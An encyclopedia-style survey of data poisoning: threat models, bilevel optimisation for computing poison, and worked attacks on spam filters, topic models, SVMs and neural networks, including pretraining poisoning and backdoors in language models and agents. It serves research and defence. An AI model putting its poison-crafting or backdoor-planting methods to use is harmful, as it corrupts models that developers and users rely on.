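# Data poisoning of machine learning systems trained on web-scale or user-contributed data

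## What is data poisoning, and what does an attacker need?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to alter the resulting machine learning model. An attacker only needs to get some material into the data that someone else will train on, for instance by posting comments on web pages or rating products from invented accounts. This doesn't require breaking into the developer's computers or editing any code.

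A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training set holds examples, each usually an input x together with the right answer y (its label). A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) falls from y, and the training procedure changes the parameters until the summed loss is small. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual version as

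f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

where the sum runs over the whole training set and the term λρ(f) penalises needlessly complicated functions. Each example adds one term to the sum. Nothing in the formula separates an honest term from a planted one, and both pull on the final model. Most learning methods also assume that the training data and the data the model meets later come from the same distribution. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, and an attacker who writes part of the training set can break it.

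### Who writes the training data

Outsiders can write part of the training data because good examples are expensive and the public supplies them for free. A classifier sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, classifies email and often retrains on messages that strangers sent and users reported. A recommender system ranks films, products or posts for each person using everyone's ratings and clicks, so anyone who can open an account can contribute data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its developers train it mostly on pages from the public web.

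Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, makes up 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found that 3.4% had comment sections, which contain text that the site's owner did not write.

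A much smaller system shows how little it can take. *WAPP* (2026) studies a web firewall that works out from live traffic what normal input looks like, so that every visitor supplies training data. On one username field, with 990 clean records, the resulting rules degraded when 0.2% of the traffic was malicious and broke at 0.5%. That is around two and five requests. (The experiment did assume that those requests had already got past the firewall's existing attack signatures.)

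A further distinction applies to language models, which are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of general text of mixed quality. Post-training then turns this model into an assistant or an agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code or browsing). In the standard method, developers first train the model on example answers. They then collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to score answers based on those comparisons, and use the scores to adjust the first model.

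Post-training data is smaller and gets more scrutiny, but many people also handle it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations typically rely on crowdsourcing or open-source contributors for it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mention outside contractors whom an attacker might infiltrate, but concede that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less. An outsider can poison pretraining data more easily. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) observes that the attacker only has to put content on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access to a later part of the developer's pipeline.

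### Evasion, prompt injection and retrieval

People often use "poisoning" for attacks that leave the training data alone. The confusion matters in practice, since the remedies differ.

Evasion changes the input to a finished model. For example, a spammer might pad a message with innocent words so that a filter lets it through, but the filter stays the same for the next message. Poisoning changes the model itself for everyone who uses it, which is why *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, stresses how long the effects of poisoning can last.

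Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached document through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of deployed language models to this shared channel. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and a model that processes that text may carry out the instruction without any change to its parameters.

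A system that uses retrieval looks up documents when it receives a question and writes its answer from them. A false page among those documents can change the answer even if it contains no hidden instruction. Vassilev and colleagues classify the ability to alter such material as "resource control" and distinguish it from the "training data control" that poisoning requires.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What ends the effect |
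| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | An input to a finished model | The attacker stops altering inputs |
| Prompt injection | Instructions inside material the model reads | Removing the material |
| False pages in retrieval | Claims inside material the model reads | Removing the page from the search results |
| Data poisoning | Training data | Retraining or repairing the model |

The categories in the table can overlap. A false web page can mislead a chatbot that retrieves it and later be collected in a training crawl. Some researchers also speak of backdoors in an agent's long-term memory or document store, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists such work alongside attacks on training data. Under the definition used here, these attacks are data poisoning only if someone trains a model on the material. In model poisoning, by contrast, the attacker controls the model's parameters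 directly, for example by publishing a doctored model for others to download.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker under which a result holds. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous poisoning is comes from differences in these assumptions, so it helps to check what the attacker in each experiment wanted, knew and could change.

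An indiscriminate attack makes a model worse overall. The attacker might want to sabotage the model or, in the case of a spam filter, make people switch it off.

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the output for chosen inputs, items or topics without affecting the rest. In a toy example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer planning a campaign first sends harmless messages that contain the same words as the coming advertisement in a different order. The two are identical to a filter that only counts words. If the filter retrains on the harmless messages, labeled as legitimate, it will pass the advertisement too.

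A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 with image classifiers. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put images with the patch into that class. Because a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, ordinary testing can miss the backdoor.

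Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks on predictive systems that require control over both training data and later inputs, since somebody has to supply the trigger. Controlling inputs is less of an obstacle with language models, because users can type the trigger themselves. For example, Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who makes a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that people asking about those topics get no useful reply.

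Many authors now call indiscriminate attacks "availability attacks" and group targeted attacks and backdoors together as "integrity attacks". *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes this distinction between general loss of quality and planted behaviour. In the 2010 scheme of Barreno and colleagues, however, an integrity attack let harmful input through and an availability attack blocked good input, and either could be targeted or indiscriminate. Training a filter to block one competitor's email was a targeted availability attack, a combination that the newer usage doesn't include.

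The usual goals don't cover every attack. The attack in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) changes how often two features occur together in a training set while keeping the frequency of each one fixed. Suppose hats and smiles each appear in half of a set of portraits, independently. An attacker could edit the portraits so that most people in hats are smiling, while keeping the total number of hats and smiles the same. A check that counted hats and smiles separately would not detect the change. Mohus and colleagues showed that image generators trained on such data reproduce the false association with no visible loss of quality.

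Researchers classify attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know the training data, the type of model and its settings, black-box attackers know almost nothing, and grey-box attackers fall in between. White-box assumptions are rarely realistic and are mainly used to test a defence against the worst case. An attacker who knows less can often collect similar data, train a substitute model and compute the poison against it, hoping that the poison also works on the real target. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, most black-box poisoning attacks up to that point worked this way. Web poisoning can require even less knowledge. The attacker whom Graf and colleagues describe does not know which pages a crawler will visit, but can run the publicly released filtering tools on a draft before posting it.

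When an attack works in the laboratory but not in practice, the reason is most often its assumption about what the attacker can change. Adding items is usually easiest, since an attacker can do it through a comment form or a new account. Editing existing items requires a site that permits it, or control of the site. Deleting items generally requires access to the dataset or its source, so it is closer to an insider's attack. Whether an attacker can relabel items, which researchers call label flipping, depends on who assigns the labels.

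When someone else assigns the labels, the attacker needs a clean-label attack, in which every planted example carries a label that looks correct to a human. Malware detection is the standard case. Anyone may submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus tools decide whether to label it malicious. Vassilev and colleagues consider clean-label backdoors the more realistic kind, though these typically need more poison samples. The restriction on labels mostly disappears in language-model pretraining, where each label is just the next token in the document, so whoever writes the document also writes the labels.

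### Poison rate and poison count

Poison rate and poison count both measure the extent of an attacker's reach. The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker planted or altered, and the poison count is the number of such items.

Older theory measures an attacker's control as a fraction of the training data. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if an attacker has arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples, then in general no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 5%, this threshold is just under 5% of the examples. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of a given attack on a given model.

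In web-scale training sets, the same number of poisoned documents can amount to very different poison rates. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. This is a rate of 0.0035% in a training set of 12 billion tokens, the standard size for their smallest model, and 0.00016% in the 260 billion tokens of their largest, about 22 times lower. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, which earlier work had assumed, the larger set would need 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. In their experiments, success depended on the count rather than the rate, which matters because an attacker who could easily write 250 documents might well give up at 155,000.

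### From spam filters to web crawls

The practical study of these attacks grew out of work on spam filters. In 2004 and 2005 Wittel and Wu, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that spam could get past a statistical filter if it contained words typical of legitimate mail. This was called "Bayesian poisoning", after the rule of probability that such filters use, but Barreno and colleagues class it as what is now called evasion, because it did not change the filter's training. Stern, Mason and Shepherd came closer to poisoning in a 2004 technical report. They added common English words to the spam used for both training and testing, and the share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

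Attacks on training followed in 2006, against programs that watch network traffic and derive signatures for blocking worms and viruses. In one version, which Newsome and colleagues described as a "red herring" attack, the attacker puts a meaningless feature into every malicious sample that the program trains on, and the program makes that feature part of the signature. The attacker then sends malicious samples without the feature, which the signature fails to match. In the same year, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published a first taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues corrupted the training of the open-source spam filter SpamBayes so that it blocked legitimate mail. The 2010 paper extended the taxonomy and described the contest between attacker and defender as a formal game. Huang, Joseph and colleagues still called the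 field "emerging" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which grew out of a 2010 talk.

Before 2012, attackers mostly relied on tricks tailored to one program. That year, according to Cinà and colleagues, researchers first formulated poisoning as an optimisation problem, which made it possible to compute harmful training data for a whole family of models. Topic models, which sort documents by theme, were a later example. Targeted attacks and backdoors on neural networks both date from 2017.

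For most of this period, researchers simply assumed that the attacker had access to the data. Web-scale training made that assumption more plausible. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an outsider with modest funds could alter part of the public datasets used to train large models, and researchers have since trained language models from scratch on deliberately poisoned text. The potential harm has grown as models have taken on more tasks. Earlier pretraining experiments measured what a chatbot wrote, while *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines whether poisoned web text can make an agent take a harmful action after all its later training.

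## How is the smallest harmful change to a training set computed?

Suppose a program learns by averaging the numbers in its training set. The set contains 99 honest values with a mean of 10, and an attacker who can add values wants to raise the mean to 12. The honest values sum to 990, and 100 values with a mean of 12 must sum to 1,200, so adding a single value of 210 is enough.

Now suppose the program rejects any value above 20. Each planted 20 is 8 above the target, while the honest values fall short of it by a total of 198 (99 × 2). The attacker therefore needs 198/8 = 24.75 values, which rounds up to 25. The same calculation works for other limits.

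| Largest value accepted | Planted values needed |
| --- | --- |
| 210 | 1 |
| 50 | 6 |
| 20 | 25 |
| 13 | 198 |
| 12 or less | No number is enough |

So limiting what each item can contain protects this learner, even though anyone can still add data. The limit also changes what the defender has to look for. A value of 210 will probably stand out. A value of 20 might not, but the 25 planted values make up a fifth of the data.

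With the cap at 20, the attacker needs to plant that same fifth of the training set, however large it is. With 99,000 honest values, that would be 24,750 planted ones. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack their language models did not grow in proportion to the training set.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Anyone can work out by hand how an average responds to new data. With most learners, the only direct way to find out what a planted item does is to train on it, and there are far too many possible items to try. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote the attacker's task in a form that covers the average as well as much more complicated models:

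choose D to minimise R_A(θ̂) + E_A(D, D₀), where θ̂ minimises O_L(D, θ) over θ

Here D₀ is the original training set and D is the poisoned one. O_L is the learner's objective, such as the summed loss in the previous section, and θ̂ is the vector of trained parameters. The attacker's risk R_A is a function of θ̂ that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The effort E_A measures how far D departs from D₀. There may also be hard limits, such as a maximum of B items that can differ.

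Finding the smallest harmful change to a training set is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's optimisation depends on the solution of another optimisation, training. The attacker can influence the trained parameters θ̂ only by changing the training set D, and each new D produces a new model that must be evaluated.

The risk function depends on the attacker's goal. To make a classifier worse in general, the attacker holds back some clean examples and looks for the poison that maximises the model's loss on them. To cause particular mistakes, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, relabel the held-back examples with the answers the attacker wants and minimise the loss on the relabelled examples. Attacks on recommender systems can take the same two-level form.

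Which change is smallest depends on how effort is measured. In their machine-teaching paper, Mei and Zhu used the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 values slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming, and the attacker wants to make it flat. The best attack tilts the whole record slightly around its midpoint if effort is the sum of the squared changes, but alters only the last year's value if effort is the sum of the absolute changes.

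The slope implies that the tilt changes no year by more than about 5 days, although the changes total about 255 days. The other attack needs only about 170 days of changes, but it puts them all in one year, which a climatologist would almost certainly notice. An attacker who fears a check for outliers would therefore want a different effort function from one who can edit only a few records.

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves all of them efficiently. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) note that even simple cases include the subset-sum problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The attacker in the averaging example would face a similar problem if the planted values had to come from a fixed list. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) showed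 that greedy algorithms, which make the best single choice at each step, have theoretical guarantees for one family of NP-hard attacks.

When data can vary continuously, the attacker can also use calculus to work out how a small change in the data would change the fitted model. The attacker then moves the data in the direction that most helps the attack, and repeats the process.

### Changing what a topic model shows

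Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, used this approach to attack latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model for summarising large collections of text. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It assumes that each word in a document is produced by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic.

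The learner receives only the number of times each word occurs in each document, not the topics themselves, and it searches for topics that would make those counts likely. A user typically looks at the most probable words in each topic to infer what the topic is about. If money or policy depends on that interpretation, someone may have a reason to change the words.

The attacker starts with the topics that LDA finds in the clean collection and edits one of them, for example by raising the probability of a chosen word until it enters the top ten. The attacker's risk measures the distance between the edited topics, φ*, and the topics that LDA will find in the poisoned collection, φ̂. A simple version adds up the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, which also penalises accidental damage to the other topics.

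**The edit budget.** The attacker changes the word counts by adding words to documents or removing them, up to a fixed limit.

**The learner's optimality conditions.** Fitting LDA exactly is impractical, so a common method, variational inference, looks for the closest match within a family of simpler probability distributions. Let m_dv be the number of times word v occurs in document d, and let r_dvk be the share of those occurrences that the method credits to topic k. Once the search has settled, the results satisfy

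η_kv = β + Σ_d m_dv r_dvk  and  φ̂_kv = η_kv / Σ_u η_ku

The number η_kv is the amount of word v credited to topic k across the whole collection, plus a small constant β. Dividing it by the total for topic k gives the probability of word v in that topic. Other equations relate the shares r to η and to each document's mixture of topics.

Together, these equations are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions, which any solution of the learner's training problem must satisfy. The attacker can therefore replace the inner minimisation with these equations, which leaves a single constrained optimisation problem.

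**The gradient.** Write all the equations together as F(M, η) = 0, where M holds the word counts and η now stands for everything the learner estimates. If the attacker changes M slightly, η has to shift in such a way that F stays at zero. By the implicit function theorem, the shift is

∂η/∂M = −(∂F/∂η)⁻¹ ∂F/∂M

and the chain rule turns this into the effect of each word count on the attacker's risk. The difficulty is the inverse. With ten topics and a vocabulary of 5,000 words there are 50,000 values of η_kv alone, so the matrix has at least 2.5 billion entries.

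An approximation that takes less computation avoids the inversion by holding the shares r fixed. One more occurrence of word v in document d then raises η_kv by r_dvk. This ignores how the edit changes the way LDA assigns other words to topics, but it still helps the attacker find documents where LDA would assign the new word to the intended topic.

The attacker moves the word counts a small step in the direction that lowers the risk, brings them back within the budget, refits the model and repeats. Small steps require fractional counts, but a real document's word counts are whole numbers, so the attacker rounds them at the end. The procedure finds a local optimum, meaning that no slight adjustment would improve the attack, though a quite different set of edits might.

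Mei and Zhu demonstrated the attack in extensive experiments, but they assume an attacker who can use the clean collection to calculate the changes and can edit existing documents, which is harder to arrange than posting new ones. The size of the change must also depend on the word, since one already close to the topic's top ten needs a smaller change to get there than one that hardly occurs in the topic.

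Defenders can run the same calculation. In their machine-teaching paper, Mei and Zhu suggest flagging the training data that an optimal attack would probably alter, so that human analysts know where to look. For the lake record, that could mean checking the most extreme value. But defenders have to guess the attacker's goal and effort function, and the attack that tilts the whole record leaves no single suspicious year. Mei and Zhu also warn against relying on "robust learning" methods that prepare a model for corrupted inputs after training, because these methods assume that the training data is clean.

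Topic models are also vulnerable to evasion. *EvaLDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaced about 1% of the words in a document, without changing the trained model, and moved a chosen topic from tenth to around seventh place in that document. An author might do this to influence which reviewers a conference assigns to a paper.

### Poisoning as teaching

Mei and Zhu came to these attacks from machine teaching, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. This is the reverse of ordinary machine learning, where the data is given and the model is unknown.

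A learner can need far fewer examples when they are well chosen than when they are random. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that has to find the threshold between 0 and 1 that separates two classes of numbers. With randomly drawn examples, it needs on the order of 1,000 to find the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it needs around 10. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs to show it only two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above.

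A poisoner is in the same position as the teacher, but usually has to work against honest data already in the training set. In the averaging example, a teacher starting with no data could produce a mean of 12 with one value of 12. The attacker needs a value of 210 because the training set already contains 99 honest values.

The teacher also has to know how the learner works, including its settings. Suppose a program fits a line y = θx through the origin, with a penalty λ that shrinks the slope towards zero. From a single example (x, y) it learns the slope xy/(x² + λ). A teacher who wants a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1 can supply the point (1, 2), since 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If λ is really 2, the program learns a slope of 2/3. An attacker who is wrong about the victim's settings misses the target in the same way, which is why the exact calculations in this literature mostly assume white-box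 knowledge.

### One planted digit against a support vector machine

Three years before the topic-model attack, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied the same calculus to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. The boundary depends only on the training examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side. These examples satisfy known optimality conditions, so the attacker can predict how the boundary will shift when one planted point moves a little.

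Biggio and colleagues copied an example from one class, gave it the other class's label, and repeatedly shifted it in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss on a separate validation set. They updated the classifier after each shift and stopped when the loss no longer rose appreciably.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with classifiers trained on 100 images each to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they present, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Most of the damage came from the optimisation, since flipping the label alone did much less. The optimisation also changed the planted images in a way that a person can interpret. For example, the bottom of a mislabeled 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

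One image out of 101 is a poison rate of only about 1%, but with so few training images, each one has a large effect on the classifier. Biggio and colleagues also report that results varied widely between runs when they planted several points. As in the averaging example, the damage to a classifier with a straight boundary can keep growing as the planted point moves further away, so they had to limit how far it could go. In a two-dimensional test, the point ended up in a corner of the permitted box.

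This attack adjusts one point at a time. In the machine-teaching paper, Mei and Zhu adjust the whole training set together and weigh the result against the effort. In a dataset of 1,600 wines, they made alcohol look like the only property related to quality, at an effort of 370. A simpler attack that moved each wine separately needed 515. In a set of 4,601 emails, they made a spam filter ignore the word "credit" at an effort of 232, compared with 390 for erasing the word from every message. However, the attacker in both experiments could alter any item in the training set, which few outsiders can do.

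In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) observed that under certain conditions an attacker can degrade a linear classifier without computationally demanding bilevel optimisation.

### Why neural networks need approximations

The exact method becomes too expensive for neural networks. For one planted example x, Muñoz-González and colleagues give the gradient as

∇ₓL − (∇ₓ∇_w T)(∇²_w T)⁻¹ ∇_w L

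where w stands for the model's parameters, T is the training loss and L is the loss on the held-back examples, which the attacker wants to raise. The matrix ∇²_w T, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of parameters. With p parameters, the memory it takes grows as p² and the time to invert it as p³. A network with a million parameters is tiny by current standards, yet its Hessian has a trillion entries, or about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each.

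Some methods solve the equations without storing the matrix. But the formula assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, and training a large network to that precision may take too much computation. A network can also have many minima, so the optimality conditions don't determine which model results from training.

Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore replaced training to convergence with a fixed number of training steps. Each step computes new parameters from the old ones, so they could apply the chain rule backwards from the last step to the first and add up the planted example's influence. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the program reconstructs them by running the updates in reverse. The number of steps can be small, and their main experiments used between 60 and 200.

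On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, planted data that made up 15% of the training set raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a small neural network to 25%. Poison computed against one linear classifier worked about as well on the other and had a weaker but noticeable effect on the network. Poison computed against the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers, so an attacker who computes poison against a substitute model can't assume that a more sophisticated substitute will work better.

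*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes most other poisoning methods as heuristics for this bilevel problem. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that MetaPoison, one of the more direct approximations, made bilevel attacks practical at a larger scale. It is one of several methods that "unroll" training, or differentiate through a limited number of training steps. The 2020 survey also reports that more efficient computation eventually allowed a targeted attack on models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

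Gradient matching computes the poison without following the training process. Suppose an attacker wants a model to learn a particular example but can't put it in the training data. The attacker takes an already trained model, computes the direction in which the example would push its parameters, and adjusts the poison until it pushes them in nearly the same direction.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) applies this to language-model pretraining, making a model learn a secret response to a secret prompt even though the pair never appears in the training text. As with the word counts in LDA, a word can't be moved a small step towards another word. The method therefore replaces each token with a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, optimises the probabilities, and then draws actual tokens from them.

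Exact gradients have since become feasible again. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note that the direct approach would need terabytes of storage even for a toy digit classifier. Their method saves the training state at only a few points and reruns the steps in between as needed. By their formula, 1,000 training steps require storing roughly 30 states and about four times the computation of ordinary training. They report that the method scales to models with billions of parameters.

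The first gradients Engstrom and colleagues obtained this way were mostly useless, and often infinite, because small changes in the data caused abrupt changes in the outcome of standard training. They made the outcome vary more smoothly by changing the training procedure, for example by rescaling the network's final output. They then used the gradients for an indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%.

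Earlier indiscriminate attacks on this benchmark therefore had weak results partly because they used poor approximations, so those results are weaker evidence than they seemed of how well neural networks resist poison. But the new attack assumes that the attacker has the full training set and knows the learning algorithm, and it works best when training is smooth. An outsider who only contributes data can't choose how a developer trains, so poison computed on a smooth substitute would still have to work on the developer's actual training process.

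## How are classifiers poisoned?

An attacker doesn't always need gradients to poison a classifier. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on the SpamBayes filter, which had over 700,000 downloads at the time. The attack used emails full of ordinary words and required little more than a dictionary.

### Ordinary words in spam

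SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Leaving aside a correction that pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, the score of a word w is

score(w) = S / (S + H)

where S is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain w, and H is the share of legitimate messages that do.

Suppose a company has trained its spam filter on 100 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages. An attacker sends ten emails that each contain all the words in the table below. The company correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter.

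| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it, before the attack | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| meeting | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| budget | 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| plumber | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

"Meeting" still counts slightly in a message's favour because it is so common in legitimate mail, but the two rarer words now look like signs of spam. SpamBayes classifies a message using up to 150 of its most extreme word scores, so a real email with enough words like those two will end up in the spam folder.

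Adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the scores of the other words, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 such emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

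The attacker controlled only the body text of these emails. They were spam, so the filter could be poisoned even if the victim labeled every one of them correctly. The 1% figure counts messages, which understates the size of the attack. At 204 emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together, a poison rate of about 86% by tokens. A defender who checked message lengths would probably have noticed the attack.

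A second version of the attack is harder to notice. Suppose a contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably include, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. In the experiment, the attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, yet the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. Missing a word does little harm to the attack because that word's score barely changes. In the example above, leaving out "meeting" would have lowered its score only from 0.09 to 0.08. The filter's accuracy on other mail can stay much the same, so the customer may never learn that a message is missing.

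### Wrong labels on genuine data

Label flipping requires some influence over labelling, which outsiders sometimes have. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022, first published 2015) give the example of spam filters that retrain on users' reports. Anyone with an account can report a legitimate message as spam. They also mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asked users to check its decisions.

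The attacker has to decide which labels to flip. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels out of 100, far too many to try, so Xiao and colleagues used approximations. One of them looks for a set of labels that the clean classifier would get badly wrong but a new classifier could fit easily. These flips all pull the boundary in the same direction. The experiments were white-box, to measure the worst case.

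Flipping labels at random does much less harm, since many of the flips push the model in opposite directions. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and again on 8,000 images of clothing. On the digits, flipping 400 labels, or 5%, lowered the accuracy of logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) by 2.4 percentage points, and flipping 1,600 lowered it by 7 points. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost as much as 1 point on either dataset.

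A defender can notice label flipping from a drop in accuracy on clean test data, or by looking at a flipped example and seeing, for instance, a 7 labeled 1. However, the images themselves look normal, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* counts as an advantage over attacks that leave strange marks on them. A check that looks only for unusual images would miss the attack.

### Data that resists indiscriminate attacks

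Some datasets are much harder to poison than others, even for an attacker who knows everything about the training process. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the strongest known attacks against linear classifiers, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. They call an attack effective only if it raises the error rate by more percentage points than the percentage of poison added. By that standard, Khan and Abusaqer's random flips were effective in only one of 18 test conditions, and barely.

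| Task | Added error at 3% poison |
| --- | --- |
| Telling handwritten 6 from 9, or 1 from 7 | Under 4 points |
| Telling dogs from fish | About 9 points |
| Telling spam from legitimate mail (Enron emails) | Over 30 points |

The different attacks had similar effects on any given dataset, so the choice of attack doesn't explain the gap between datasets. The difficulty of the task doesn't explain it either. When Suya and colleagues made the spam dataset easier to classify by removing the emails closest to the boundary, it remained just as vulnerable. Adult, another standard dataset, had a high error rate before any poisoning but resisted every attack.

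Suya and colleagues found that a linear classifier is harder to poison when its classes are far apart, when each class is tightly clustered, and when the attacker has little freedom in what a planted example can contain. With a wide gap between two classes, the boundary can shift far before it misclassifies any honest examples. Restricting the content of planted examples limits how far each one can move the boundary, like the cap in the previous section's averaging example.

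Suya and colleagues also derived upper limits on what any attack of this kind could achieve, and these largely account for the differences between datasets. This suggests that the digits weren't safe just because the attacks were weak, although weak attacks did explain the apparent safety of some neural networks. The result covers only linear classifiers and general loss of accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a targeted attack or a backdoor on the same data. Even a small increase in error can matter, since a rise from 1% to 4% means four times as many mistakes.

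### Correctly labelled images that move the boundary

A neural network converts an image into a new list of numbers at each layer. The list that reaches the last layer is the image's feature representation, and the last layer separates the classes with straight boundaries in the space of these features. Two images that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to attack a classifier without controlling any labels. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify one particular photo of a fish, the target t, as a dog. The attacker takes a photo of a dog, the base b, and computes the poison image

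p = argmin over x of [ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖² ]

where f(x) stands for the features of image x. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. The number β sets the balance between them.

A person who sees the poison image will label it a dog. During training, the network has to move its boundary to put that image on the dog side. The unaltered target fish image lies at almost the same point, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

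In the first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, using 1,800 photos of dogs and fish and one poison image. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test photos as the target, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on the remaining photos fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attacker needed to know the network, which is plausible when developers build on a public one, but not the other training images. But the conditions favoured the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images and so could fit every image exactly, including the poison.

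When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poison image failed. The earlier layers changed so that the poison again had the features of its own class, while the target stayed where it was in feature space. To prevent this, they made 50 poison images from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. Fifty images is 0.1% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The network then misclassified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make the network classify an airplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the time for those the network had been least sure about.

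The defender sees correct labels and normal accuracy, and at most faint ghosting in some of the images. People are poor at spotting such images. *SAGE* describes a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poison samples that had altered content and correct labels.

### Backdoors

The clean-label attack above changes the classification of one image that the attacker chooses in advance, whereas a backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) assumes that a user pays someone else to train a network and checks the result on private test data. The attacker is the contractor, who controls the training images, their labels and the training settings.

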